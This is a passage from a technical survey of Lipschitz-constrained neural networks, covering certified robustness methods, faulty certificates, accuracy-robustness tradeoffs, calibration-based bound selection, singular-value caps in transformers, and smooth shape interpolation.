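|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | 98.3% | 72.4% | 21.0% | 2.0% |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 98.3% | 73.7% | 20.4% | 1.4% |
| Parseval network | 98.3% | 71.4% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
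| Lipschitz-margin training | 96.4% | 86.9% | 55.1% | 17.7% |

The spectral-norm penalty was hardly better than weight decay. Tsuzuku and colleagues say this is because the penalty does nothing to enlarge the margins and because the batch normalisation layers cancel its effect on the weights. Their own method includes those layers in L. The networks date from 2018, but both reasons still apply.

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, built the certificate into the network's output by adding an extra class that means "cannot certify". In this design, called GloRo, the extra class's score is the highest that any other class could reach, relative to the predicted class, after an input change of size ε. In the example with scores of 5 and 3 and L = 10, the extra class scores 4.41 at ε = 0.1, which is below 5, so the prediction is certified. At ε = 0.2 it scores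 5.83, so the network outputs "cannot certify" instead. The extra class is never the correct label, so ordinary training penalizes predicting it and so discourages unnecessary steepness.

Leino and colleagues got better results by separating the two aims. Their auxiliary loss, added to the main loss in the usual way, is λ times a measure of how far the extra class shifts the predicted probabilities.

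L bounds the slope over the whole input space, while a certificate needs only a bound near one input. Leino and colleagues proved that using a global bound need not reduce the number of points that can be certified. If a classifier's local slopes certify a finite set of points, some other classifier makes the same predictions on those points and certifies them all with a single global constant. This second classifier's score rises steadily with distance from the boundary between classes, so it is equally steep everywhere. The theorem does not show that training will find such a classifier.

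### Penalised and built-in bounds

*Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) extended GloRo to deeper networks. Residual blocks were the obstacle, because the usual bound for a block x + g(x), 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of g, can be loose. If g(x) = −0.5x, the bound is 1.5, but the block halves its input. The paper's network, LiResNet, makes g linear and applies the nonlinear activation after the block. The whole block is then a single linear map, and power iteration can estimate its spectral norm directly.

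They also introduced a new loss, EMMA. GloRo pushes back only the closest rival class, which keeps changing when there are many classes. On a dataset with 200 classes, the closest rival changed from one pass over the data to the next for more than 30% of images early in training. EMMA instead raises the scores of all the wrong classes at once. LiResNet certified 35.0% of ImageNet test images at 36/255, the first ImageNet certificates that were both fast and deterministic.

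LiResNet's training discourages a large bound but does not fix it in advance. This does not weaken the certificate, because the formula works with any value of L, including one computed after training.

Other researchers build networks in which L cannot exceed 1. Dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, as in the earlier example of reparameterisation, would be enough, but it can leave the network much less sensitive in some directions than the bound allows. If each of ten layers preserves lengths in one direction and shrinks them to a third in another, lengths in the second direction shrink by a factor of about 59,000 after all ten, and margins that depend on that direction almost vanish. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, whose singular values all equal 1, so they preserve every distance.

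One way to get an orthogonal matrix is to learn an unrestricted matrix θ and take the matrix exponential of θ − θᵀ. In the 2 × 2 case, θ − θᵀ has zeros on the diagonal and off-diagonal entries −t and t, and its exponential is a rotation by the angle t. Every θ gives an orthogonal matrix, so standard optimisers work, but the exponential adds computation to every training step.

### LipNeXt

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) avoids the conversion by storing the orthogonal matrices themselves. Each update multiplies a matrix by a small rotation calculated from the gradient. Because the rotation is small, the first few terms of the exponential series, such as I + A + A²/2, approximate it accurately enough. The errors still accumulate, so once per pass over the data the optimiser replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

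LipNeXt also has no convolutions. The paper proves that a filter applied to a single channel, with the image wrapping round at its edges, preserves all distances only if it has one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and, if the entry is −1, reverses its sign. LipNeXt therefore shifts a quarter of its channels by one position, some in each of four directions, and mixes channels with the orthogonal matrices. Its activation takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels.

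The design trains stably in bfloat16, whereas LiResNet's numbers occasionally overflowed in that format. This helped the team scale it to 2 billion parameters. The ImageNet results below come from separate networks for the two radii:

| Network | Parameters | Extra generated images | Clean, trained for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean, trained for 1 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
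| LiResNet | 51 million | no | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| LiResNet++ | 83 million | yes | 49.0% | 38.3% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | no | 49.3% | 37.6% | – | – |
| BRONet | 86 million | yes | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

BRONet, from 2025, builds its orthogonal layers from reflections. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt certifies only half a percentage point more images than the better BRONet and has about 23 times as many parameters, although it uses no generated images. Its lead in clean accuracy is larger. At radius 1, it certifies 8.2 percentage points more images than LiResNet and has more than twice the clean accuracy, but LiResNet is about 40 times smaller and is the only earlier network in that comparison.

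LipNeXt itself did improve with size. Making a 32-layer network four times wider raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% on 400 of the ImageNet classes. Adding layers stopped helping at about 64 layers.

On the small images of CIFAR-10, Hu and colleagues compared more designs, all trained with extra images from a diffusion model:

| Control of L | Parameters | Clean | Certified at 36/255 | At 72/255 | At 108/255 |
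|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on the bound | 83 million | 86.7% | 78.1% | 67.0% | 54.2% |
| Built in, LOT | 59 million | 85.7% | 76.4% | 65.1% | 52.2% |
| Built in, SOC | 83 million | 86.6% | 78.2% | 67.0% | 54.1% |
| Built in, BRO | 68 million | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| Built in, LipNeXt | 256 million | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| Built in, LipNeXt | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

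The penalty comes within half a point of BRO in every column. At radius 36/255, it beats four of the six designs of similar size with a built-in bound in the full comparison. On CIFAR-100, it beats BRO at the largest radius. These results give little evidence that building in the bound gives better certificates than penalising it.

The LipNeXt networks in this table are three to seven times larger than most of the others. A fairer test, without generated images, included a LipNeXt with 64 million parameters. It certified 71.2% of CIFAR-10 images at 36/255, compared with 70.6% for BRONet and 69.8% for LiResNet. At 108/255, LipNeXt certified 45.9%, BRONet 42.5% and LiResNet 42.9%. The design itself therefore seems to help, mostly at larger radii.

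LipNeXt, from January 2026, is the newest image classifier that Brau and colleagues discuss in their October 2026 overview. They know of no transformer certified at comparable radii. Self-attention is the main obstacle, and the Lipschitz alternatives the LiResNet team tried were not competitive.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can also certify robustness. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of an input, runs the network on each and takes a majority vote. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the top class wins a share p of the votes against a single rival, the certified radius is σ·Ψ⁻¹(p), where Ψ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

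Brau and colleagues show that this is also a Lipschitz certificate. Once converted by Ψ⁻¹, the vote share has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ, however steep the underlying network is. The method therefore works with any classifier, including one not trained to be smooth.

But the true vote share is unknown, and estimating it takes thousands or tens of thousands of runs per image. Typical settings also allow up to a 0.1% chance that a certificate is false. In *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation*, Massena, Friedrich and colleagues (2025) certified networks that label every pixel of a street scene. They found that using a built-in Lipschitz bound was about 600 times faster than smoothing for comparable certificates. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes smoothing and Lipschitz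 networks as the two leading ways to certify robustness to changes measured by Euclidean distance, and mentions a recent hybrid of the two.

### Faulty certificates

A robustness certificate can be wrong if the program that computes it has bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found serious bugs in GloRo's published code. They took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of its second-to-last layer while doubling those of the last. This leaves the function and its product bound essentially unchanged, but the code began to compute tiny Lipschitz constants. It certified 98.42% of test images as correctly classified and robust at a radius of 1.58, but they found adversarial examples within that radius for 8,682 of the 10,000 images.

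Power iteration causes a subtler problem because it underestimates L. If the true L is 10 and the program estimates it as 8, a margin of 2 gives a radius of 0.177 instead of 0.141. This error is harmless in a penalty, but it invalidates a proof of robustness. Tobler and colleagues used Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above, and had a computer check the proof that their program is correct.

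Rounding can also make a certificate false, since the theorem assumes exact arithmetic. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, searched for false certificates in three normally trained networks and found none for ordinary test images at the standard radii. Murray then altered the digit network by adding a million to every unit in its last hidden layer and subtracting the effect in the output layer. The two changes cancel almost exactly in theory, but the huge intermediate values cause large rounding errors. Of the 9,549 images that still received certificates, at least 24 had adversarial examples within the certified radius. In a similarly altered CIFAR-10 network, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false. To prevent this, Murray calculates a limit on the rounding error and requires the margin to exceed that as well.

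### Changes outside the certificate

A valid certificate proves that the network's answer stays the same throughout the certified region, but that answer may be wrong. Certified robust accuracy counts only correct answers, but computing it requires labelled test data, so it can't show whether the answer for a new input is correct.

The certificate also covers nothing beyond the radius, and many harmless-looking changes lie far beyond it. Moving a vertical black-and-white edge by one pixel in a 28 × 28 image changes 28 pixels by the full range, a Euclidean distance of 5.3. Small changes to every pixel can also add up to a large distance. The gradient-penalised ImageNet networks described earlier were tested against changes of up to 4/255 in every colour value. On a 224 × 224 image, such changes can add up to a distance of 6.1, or 43 times the standard certified radius. These networks' accuracy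 under attack is therefore not comparable with LipNeXt's certified accuracy.

The margin argument also works for other distance measures, with a different factor in place of √2, as Luo and colleagues show in general form. L must then be a Lipschitz bound for the distance used, and a network trained for small Euclidean changes may have a poor bound for other distances.

Text needs a different measure of distance because a sentence cannot be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. A language model converts each token into a vector, and replacing one token moves that vector by a fixed amount that may be far larger than any certified radius. Brau and colleagues describe a 2025 method by Abad Rocamora and colleagues that measures changes by the number of edits and bounds each layer's response to them. A single run then certifies that a text classifier's answer will stay the same under a certain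 number of edits. This guarantee does not cover a paraphrase that keeps the meaning but changes most of the words.

### Networks that are too insensitive

A larger certified radius is not always better, because some small changes alter the right answer. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this with handwritten digits in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*. They took a network with a certified accuracy of 87% when every pixel could change by up to 0.4 of the full brightness range. Within that limit, they altered images so that people would read a different digit. Because the network's answers stayed the same, as certified, they matched the human labels on only 60% of the images altered by an algorithm and 12% of those altered by hand.

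The problem is using a simple distance to measure changes in meaning. In one ImageNet photograph, replacing a goldfinch with a pineapple changed the image by a Euclidean distance of 19, while random noise of the same size left the bird recognisable. Tramèr and colleagues proved that constructing a distance that always ranks changes in meaning as larger than other changes is as hard as solving the classification task.

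How much this matters depends on the radius. A limit of 0.4 per pixel is extreme, and current ImageNet certificates reach only 36/255 or 1, far below 19. But Tramèr and colleagues found that even digit classifiers trained to resist changes below 0.1 per pixel missed more changes that turned one digit into another than undefended classifiers did. They expect the same conflict in other image tasks once networks become robust to large enough changes.

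## What smoothness costs in task performance

Smooth networks usually perform worse on their main task than ordinary networks. This drop in performance can have three causes, each requiring a different remedy.

A function with a small Lipschitz constant K cannot fit some targets accurately, whatever the network design or training method. Suppose a model has one input, and its targets at x = 0 and x = 1 are 0 and 5. If K may not exceed 1, the two outputs can differ by at most 1, so the best possible predictions under a squared loss are 2 and 3.

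A loose bound on K can hurt task performance when training limits the bound instead of K itself. The function |x| from the earlier example has K = 1, but no ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute it with a product bound below 2. Limiting the product bound to 1 therefore rules out |x|, even though its K is within that limit.

The limits can make training harder even when a suitable smooth function exists within them. Training may fail to find that function, need more data or computation to find it, or end at a function that works only on the training examples.

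### Do accuracy and robustness conflict?

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) argued that resistance to small input changes can inherently reduce a model's accuracy, even with unlimited data. They proved this for an artificial task with two equally common labels, +1 and −1. One strong feature equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of d weak features equals the label times a small number η, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

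When d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, a single weak feature barely predicts the label, but the average of all the weak features has mean 0.03 times the label and standard deviation 0.01. The sign of this average matches the label 99.9% of the time. An attacker who can change every feature by 0.06 can shift the mean to −0.03 times the label, which reduces the accuracy of predicting the label from that sign to 0.1%. The strong feature is always 1 or −1, so a change of 0.06 can't flip its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong feature is right 95% of the time, with or without an attack.

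No classifier can have both the higher accuracy and the robustness. A classifier with 99% accuracy is wrong on only 1% of inputs. The strong feature is misleading on 5% of inputs, so the classifier must follow the weak features in at least four-fifths of those cases. The attacker can make the other 95% of inputs look the same as those cases by reversing their weak features. The classifier then gets at most one-fifth of that 95% right, which is 19% of all inputs.

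Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, replied that real image classes do not overlap as the classes in this example do. They measured the distance between two images by the largest difference in any colour value, on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Dataset | Usual limit on changes in robustness tests | Smallest distance between training images of different classes |
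|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The figures leave out a few very noisy images and duplicates with conflicting labels. In every dataset, images of different classes are separated by more than twice the usual limit on changes to an image, so changing two such images within that limit cannot make them identical.

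Yang and colleagues proved that a smooth and accurate classifier exists for any data with such gaps. If the classes are at least 2r apart, let

f(x) = (distance to the negative class − distance to the positive class)/(2r)

On a positive example, the second distance is zero and the first is at least 2r, so f is at least 1. The slope of f is at most 1/r, so a change smaller than r cannot reduce f to zero. For CIFAR-10, r is 0.106, over three times the usual limit on such changes.

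This is a good answer for curated image datasets and small changes, but the theorem by Tsipras and colleagues still applies where classes overlap. The formula also assumes complete knowledge of where each class lies, so the proof does not show that training can find such a classifier. Even for images, resisting larger changes can inherently reduce task performance. Half the distance between digits of different classes is 0.37, close to the limit of 0.4 within which Tramèr and colleagues turned some digits into others.

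Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the loss in accuracy comes from training instead. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training produced a network that classified about 93% of attacked training images correctly but only 44% of attacked test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Its accuracy on unaltered test images was 83.5%, compared with 93.8% after ordinary training.

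Adding dropout reduced the problem in some cases. On images of house numbers, it raised the accuracy of TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, from 54.4% to 62.4% under attack and from 91.9% to 94.1% on unaltered images. On CIFAR-10, it helped TRADES but slightly lowered the robustness of two other methods. These networks are old, and the attack was ten-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack.

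*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) reached a similar conclusion with 1-Lipschitz networks (K ≤ 1). It attributes the difficulty to making robust classifiers work on new data, and stresses the amount of training data. LipNeXt's high clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fits this explanation, since it was trained on extra generated images.

### The temperature of the loss

A limit on K does not restrict which boundaries a classifier can draw between classes. If a network has K = 50, dividing all its scores by 50 gives K = 1 without changing any classification or making the network easier to attack. In *Pay attention to your loss*, Béthune, Boissin and colleagues (2021) showed this flexibility by training a 1-Lipschitz network to fit random labels on CIFAR-100 images with 99.96% accuracy. They acknowledge that a limit on K does restrict regression, where the size of the output matters.

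They attribute the poor accuracy of many earlier 1-Lipschitz classifiers partly to the loss. For a classifier with a single score f(x) and labels y of +1 or −1, the usual loss on one example is

log(1 + e^(−τ·y·f(x)))

The temperature τ multiplies the scores, and standard software sets it to 1. An ordinary network can compensate for a low temperature by enlarging its scores, but a 1-Lipschitz network can enlarge them only a little.

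A small example shows the effect. Suppose 45% of examples lie at x = 0 with label +1, and 45% at x = 10 with label −1. Another 5% lie at x = −1 with label −1, and the last 5% at x = 11 with label +1. A 1-Lipschitz function can classify all of them correctly, but its score at 0 must then be below 1, because the score has to be negative at −1. Minimising the loss gives these results:

| τ | Score at x = 0 (should be positive) | Score at x = −1 (should be negative) | Accuracy |
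|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 | 4 | 90% |
| 1 | 2.34 | 1.34 | 90% |
| 10 | 0.61 | −0.39 | 100% |

The scores at 10 and 11 mirror these. When τ is low, the loss falls almost in proportion to the margin, so large margins on 90% of the examples outweigh errors on the other 10%. Once τ exceeds about 2.8, the best function classifies every example correctly.

With a single score and K = 1, the certified radius equals the size of the score. Raising τ from 0.1 to 10 therefore increases accuracy by ten percentage points but reduces the radius at x = 0 from 5 to 0.61. Part of this trade-off is unavoidable because the points at −1 and 0 have different labels and are only 1 apart, so no classifier can get both right and protect both against changes larger than 0.5.

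Béthune and colleagues proved that as the temperature τ approaches zero, training maximises the average certified margin, counting errors as negative. The best function is then the critic of a Wasserstein GAN, which can have an error rate close to one half even when the classes do not overlap. At very high temperatures, training is much like that of an ordinary network. With a well-chosen temperature, a small 1-Lipschitz network reached 88.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the harm from an unsuitable temperature is avoidable.

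### Smooth fits to noisy data

Smoothness can also require a larger network. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that fitting data smoothly can take d times as many parameters as merely fitting them, where d is the number of input values. For n training examples and p parameters, their lower limit on the Lipschitz constant is, apart from a constant factor,

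K ≥ √(nd/p)

Quadrupling the number of parameters halves this limit. For K to be around 1, p must be about nd. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 colour values each, so nd is about 154 million. This figure is only a rough guide because of the constant factor.

The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The labels contain random noise, and the model fits them more closely than that noise would allow if it predicted only the average label for each input.
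- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a small Lipschitz constant is nearly constant on most of them. Gaussian inputs in many dimensions have this property.
- The model's outputs change smoothly with its weights, and the weights are not enormous.

The result follows from a counting argument. Under isoperimetry, a given smooth function is extremely unlikely to match the noise in n labels by chance. A match becomes likely only if the network can represent a vast number of different functions, which requires many parameters.

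Without isoperimetry, the requirement may be much weaker. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) found that about n parameters may be enough for some distributions. According to *Does Order Matter* (2026), that paper also gives a lower bound on K that grows as n^(1/d) for general bounded inputs. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is only 1.004. *Does Order Matter* also cites a recent extension of the original law from squared loss to common classification losses.

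The law describes an unavoidable tradeoff between smoothness and fit for networks of a given size, but only if they fit the noise. A network that doesn't fit the noise avoids this tradeoff and may also do better on new data. The law is also compatible with the random-label experiment, because a classifier can put every example on the correct side of a boundary with tiny scores that would fit the labels poorly under a squared loss.

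Furuya and colleagues proved that transformers can be designed to be Lipschitz and still approximate any function within their smoothness limits. The theorem applies to functions with a single output and bounded inputs, with any number of tokens in the context.

The theorem does not limit how many layers or parameters the network may need, and there are no experiments. It also does not cover language models, which produce a score for every token in their vocabulary, because the proof repeatedly takes the larger or smaller of two outputs, and this has no natural equivalent for vectors. Enforcing smoothness through a loose bound could still reduce task performance, because the theorem requires the complete function to be smooth but does not require a computable bound to confirm it.

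### Choosing L by calibration

Changing the temperature of a 1-Lipschitz network's loss is equivalent to changing the network's permitted Lipschitz bound L. *LiST* (Chiron, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026) uses this equivalence to choose L automatically. The criterion is calibration, meaning that the network's probabilities match its accuracy. For example, answers to which it assigns a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time.

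A small L keeps the scores close together, which makes the network underconfident. A large L allows overconfidence. LiST sets aside 10% of the training images and, after each pass over the rest, finds the number T by which dividing the scores gives the best probabilities on the images set aside. It then updates the bound:

new L = L/T

If L = 40 and T = 1.25, the network is overconfident, and the new bound is 40/1.25 = 32. Training continues until L stops changing. On CIFAR-10, runs that started with L between 0.01 and 10 ended within 3% of one another, and L settled at about 35. LiST then fixes L, returns the held-out images to the training set and trains further.

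Dividing the scores only after training would also improve calibration, but it would not change the certified radius. One cannot find the right L by training a single 1-Lipschitz network and rescaling it, because a network trained under a looser bound learns a different and more accurate function. Chiron and colleagues found that multiplying a 1-Lipschitz network's scores by 1.85 gave the best calibration, but among networks trained with different bounds, the one with L = 32 was best calibrated.

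The table gives their CIFAR-10 results. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The attack is AutoAttack, which can change each image by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.5, whereas the certificates only cover changes of up to 36/255, or about 0.14.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.0% | 4.7% | 0.3% | – |
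| Adversarial | 87.0% | 7.7% | 61.9% | – |
| L = 1 | 63.1% | 23.0% | 47.5% | 55.9% |
| L = 4 | 78.2% | 13.5% | 51.8% | 62.1% |
| L = 16 | 85.5% | 3.2% | 46.1% | 47.2% |
| L = 32 | 86.7% | 1.6% | 41.9% | 30.8% |
| L = 128 | 88.6% | 5.5% | 32.8% | 0.8% |
| LiST | 86.6% | 0.8% | 43.3% | 34.5% |
| LiST, offset 3 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 53.0% | 63.1% |

Lowering L from 4 to 1 made the network worse on every measure. As with a low temperature, this happens because training trades correct answers on some examples for larger margins on others.

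At L = 128, the certificate covered less than 1% of the images, but AutoAttack failed on about a third of all the images, even with changes more than three times as long as the certified distance. An attack can miss harmful changes, but a gap this large suggests that the true slope is far below the bound.

LiST and adversarial training had almost the same clean accuracy, but the adversarially trained network was 18.6 percentage points more accurate under attack. If AutoAttack's results are close to the network's true robustness, a function can match LiST's accuracy and be considerably more robust. Most of LiST's shortfall in robustness would then come from looseness or training. However, adversarial training does not provide a robustness certificate.

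The offset in the last row is subtracted from the correct class's score during training, so the network needs a larger margin to achieve a low loss. Users can set the offset to make the network more robust but less accurate while keeping it well calibrated, so LiST still leaves them one setting to choose. Calibration is a sensible default for selecting L, but it does not indicate how much robustness an application needs.

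LiST also kept calibration error to about 2% or less on two harder datasets. Clean accuracy was 57.3% on CIFAR-100 and 42.8% on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes. LiST's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 is less certain, because another experiment in the paper gave 25.8% with almost the same clean accuracy.

### Capping singular values

Newhouse and colleagues wanted to choose a Lipschitz bound before training and enforce it throughout, so they compared seven ways of controlling the singular values of weight matrices. The table shows the result of applying each method once to a matrix with singular values 3, 2.5 and 1. The limit is 2 for methods that have one, and the two decay methods shrink values by 10%.

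| Method | Singular values afterwards |
|---|---|
| Weight decay | 2.7, 2.25, 0.9 |
| Spectral weight decay | 2.7, 2.5, 1 |
| Spectral normalisation | 2, 1.67, 0.67 |
| Stiefel projection | 2, 2, 2 |
| Spectral hammer | 2, 2.5, 1 |
| Spectral hard cap | 2, 2, 1 |
| Spectral soft cap | 2.01, 2.04, 0.99 |

Spectral normalisation keeps a weight matrix's singular values within the limit, but it shrinks all of them. Stiefel projection makes them all equal. The spectral hammer lowers only the largest singular value, so another can still exceed the limit.

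The two caps aim to lower only the values that are too large. The soft cap does this approximately, using only matrix multiplication. It replaces W with W − αWWᵀW, then applies the same formula to the result with a plus sign. Each singular value s therefore becomes

s′ = s − αs³, and then s″ = s′ + αs′³

The cubes make the change tiny for small values and substantial for large ones. The example in the table uses α = 0.046.

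A Muon step raises the spectral norm by at most the learning rate, so Newhouse and colleagues can calculate the smallest α that cancels this increase when the norm is at its limit. They proved that the norm then never exceeds the limit, but this guarantee does not extend to AdamW. They designed the hammer for AdamW because AdamW's steps tend to be concentrated in a few directions.

In experiments with about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 and 800 small transformers on Shakespeare's text, Muon gave both lower validation losses and lower Lipschitz bounds than AdamW. Spectral normalisation and the soft cap performed best at a given bound. On CIFAR-10, these two methods and the hard cap gave lower bounds than Muon with ordinary weight decay, and came within one percentage point of its accuracy.

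A much larger bound can bring little gain in accuracy. Two CIFAR-10 networks both reached about 45% accuracy, but the one trained using AdamW with weight decay had a bound of 7,618.8, while the one trained using Muon with the soft cap had a bound of 15.2. These bounds limit the ratio of output change to input change, with both changes measured by their root-mean-square size. Measured by Euclidean length, the bounds are about 435 and 0.87.

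Under attacks on 2,000 test images, the network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate as the permitted change grew. It assigned lower probabilities to the correct class on unaltered images, but these fell slowly under attack, while the other network's dropped sharply. The 500-fold smaller bound did not reduce accuracy in this comparison. However, the networks differed in both optimiser and constraint, so the comparison does not show which difference produced the robustness. An accuracy of 45% is also low for CIFAR-10, and a smaller bound could reduce accuracy more in a better classifier.

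A transformer with a bound below 2 reached a validation loss of 1.29 on Shakespeare's text, compared with 1.47 for a published baseline. Newhouse and colleagues warn that the baseline may not have been carefully tuned, and it used a different optimiser.

### Language models with enforced bounds

Newhouse and colleagues had to change the design of a larger transformer so that the limits on its weights would determine a bound for the whole network. They removed the normalisation layers, divided GELU by its steepest slope, 1.1289, and scaled down the attention scores and outputs. Each of the 24 residual connections combined 23/24 of its input with 1/24 of the block's output, instead of adding the two in full.

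They trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of web text. The starting point was a version of GPT-2 that other developers had optimised for fast training:

| Model | Limit on each matrix | Lipschitz bound | Training tokens | Accuracy | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast baseline | none | none | 0.7 billion | 39.4% | 148,480 |
| Spectral normalisation | 1 | 10 | 0.7 billion | 21.2% | 14 |
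| Spectral soft cap | 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 0.7 billion | 36.5% | 292 |
| Spectral hard cap | 8 | 10¹⁰⁵ | 0.7 billion | 34.8% | 71 |
| Spectral normalisation | 8 | 10¹³⁴ | 0.7 billion | 36.2% | 103 |
| Spectral normalisation | 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 2.8 billion | 39.5% | 160 |

With a bound of 10, the model predicted just over half as many tokens correctly as the baseline. Matching the baseline required a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which is too large to be a useful guarantee.

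The bound grows quickly because the worst cases multiply. With a limit of 16, a feed-forward block can magnify its input by up to 16 × 16/1.1289, or about 227. Even with a weight of 1/24, activations can therefore grow about tenfold at one residual connection. The bound for attention depends on the product of two activation sizes, so it grows even faster in later layers.

Real activations stayed far below these worst cases. Across 393,000 tokens, the largest activation in the model with the bound of 10²⁶⁴ was 160. This suggests that the bound is very loose, and that a tighter one might certify a far smaller constant at the same performance. The evidence is indirect, because small activations do not prove that the outputs change slowly, and Newhouse and colleagues did not search for the steepest change.

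Training was also less efficient, since the model that matched the baseline needed four times as much data. It still used about a third of the 8.9 billion tokens that an earlier, less optimised GPT-2 replication needed for the same loss. The low accuracy at a bound of 10 is harder to explain, because any of the three drawbacks could contribute and separating them would require a much tighter bound for transformers.

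Limiting the weights also let the model train stably without normalisation layers. With neither the limits nor the layers, it failed to train. Weight limits can therefore replace some of the usual methods for stabilising transformers, though it is not clear whether this would still work in much larger models.

### A reported gain on "impossible languages"

*Scaling Makes It Possible* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a Lipschitz constraint improves performance. The researchers fine-tuned language models on "impossible languages", made by altering English text with rules that no human language follows. For example, one reverses every sentence, and another moves a grammatical marker four words past the verb.

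They fine-tuned the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 on six such languages, with and without what they call a Lipschitz optimiser. The table gives the perplexity for each language:

| Altered language | Ordinary optimiser | Lipschitz optimiser | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words shuffled by a fixed rule | 7.37 | 6.97 | 5.4% |
| Words shuffled at random | 9.38 | 9.02 | 3.8% |
| Part of each sentence reversed | 5.47 | 5.11 | 6.6% |
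| Whole sentence reversed | 5.07 | 4.81 | 5.1% |
| Marker moved four tokens | 5.35 | 5.02 | 6.2% |
| Marker moved four words | 6.11 | 5.73 | 6.2% |

Jia and colleagues also report that the new optimiser achieved in 200 steps what the ordinary one needed 500 steps to do.

The gains are consistent, but the experiment does not show that the Lipschitz constraint caused them. The optimiser combines a cap on singular values with a squared-weight penalty and a projection that keeps the weights near their pretrained values. Jia and colleagues did not test these parts separately. The projection alone could plausibly speed up fine-tuning or reduce overfitting.

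They also say the constrained model did better on some altered languages than on natural ones. Its perplexity was 4.81 on reversed sentences, compared with 5.00 for the control on unreversed text. But the control used the ordinary optimiser, so the comparison is unfair. Running the new optimiser on unaltered English would show whether it helps with impossible languages in particular or with fine-tuning in general.

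Their theoretical explanation is also weak. They argue that a smaller Lipschitz constant keeps a model's outputs on an altered sentence close to its outputs on the original. But the next word in a reversed sentence usually differs from the next word in the original, so a good model of the altered language has to give different outputs.

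## Smoothness and control over a model's outputs

Control here means that a small change to a trained network's input produces a limited and predictable change in its output. The input might change because a designer moves a slider to reshape an object, or because a robot's sensors send its controller new readings many times a second. This definition does not cover how fine-tuning changes a network's behaviour.

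"Controllability" in control theory is a different property. A system is controllable if some sequence of inputs can take it from any state to any other in a finite time. A machine that moves 1,000 times as far as its lever can be controllable in this sense, even though a small slip of the hand moves it a long way. Conversely, an output of sin(u) changes gradually with the input u but can never reach 2.

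A constant function has a Lipschitz constant K of zero, so it is perfectly smooth, but changing its input has no effect on its output. Control needs a response that is neither too large nor zero. A smoothness penalty limits only the size of the response, so the main loss has to keep it above zero. Suppose a slider t runs from 0 to 1, and the main loss requires an output of 0 at t = 0 and 1 at t = 1. K must then be at least 1. If K is exactly 1, the output at t can be no higher than t, because it started at 0, and no lower than t, because it still has to reach 1. The smoothest function that fits both ends is therefore f(t) = t, which changes at a constant rate.

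### Moving a latent code to deform a shape

*Learning Smooth Neural Functions via Lipschitz Regularization* (Liu, Williams and colleagues, 2022) aims for this even response in networks that represent shapes. Each network takes a point in space and a latent code, a short list of numbers that selects the shape. It outputs the point's distance from the surface, negative inside the object, so the surface is where the output is zero. If code 0 stands for a ring and code 1 for a double ring, the codes in between should produce a gradual change from one to the other. An ordinary network fits both shapes but does not change smoothly between them.

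Penalising the slope at chosen codes did not solve the problem. In a test that turned a cat into a circle, Liu and colleagues penalised the slope at codes 1/3 and 2/3. The network became flat at those two codes and made the change between 0 and 1/3. Slope penalties have the same weakness between training examples.

They penalised the product bound instead, because it covers every code. Each layer i gets a learnable number cᵢ, and training minimises

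main loss + λ × softplus(c₁) × softplus(c₂) × … × softplus(c_D)

where softplus(c) = ln(1 + eᶜ), which is always positive. This value is the layer's limit. Before using a weight matrix, the layer adds up the absolute values in each row and scales down any row whose sum exceeds the limit. With a limit of 2, the row (3, −1) becomes (1.5, −0.5), while the row (0.5, 0.5) stays the same. The largest row sum is the layer's Lipschitz constant when the largest single entry measures the size of a change, so the method needs no power iteration.

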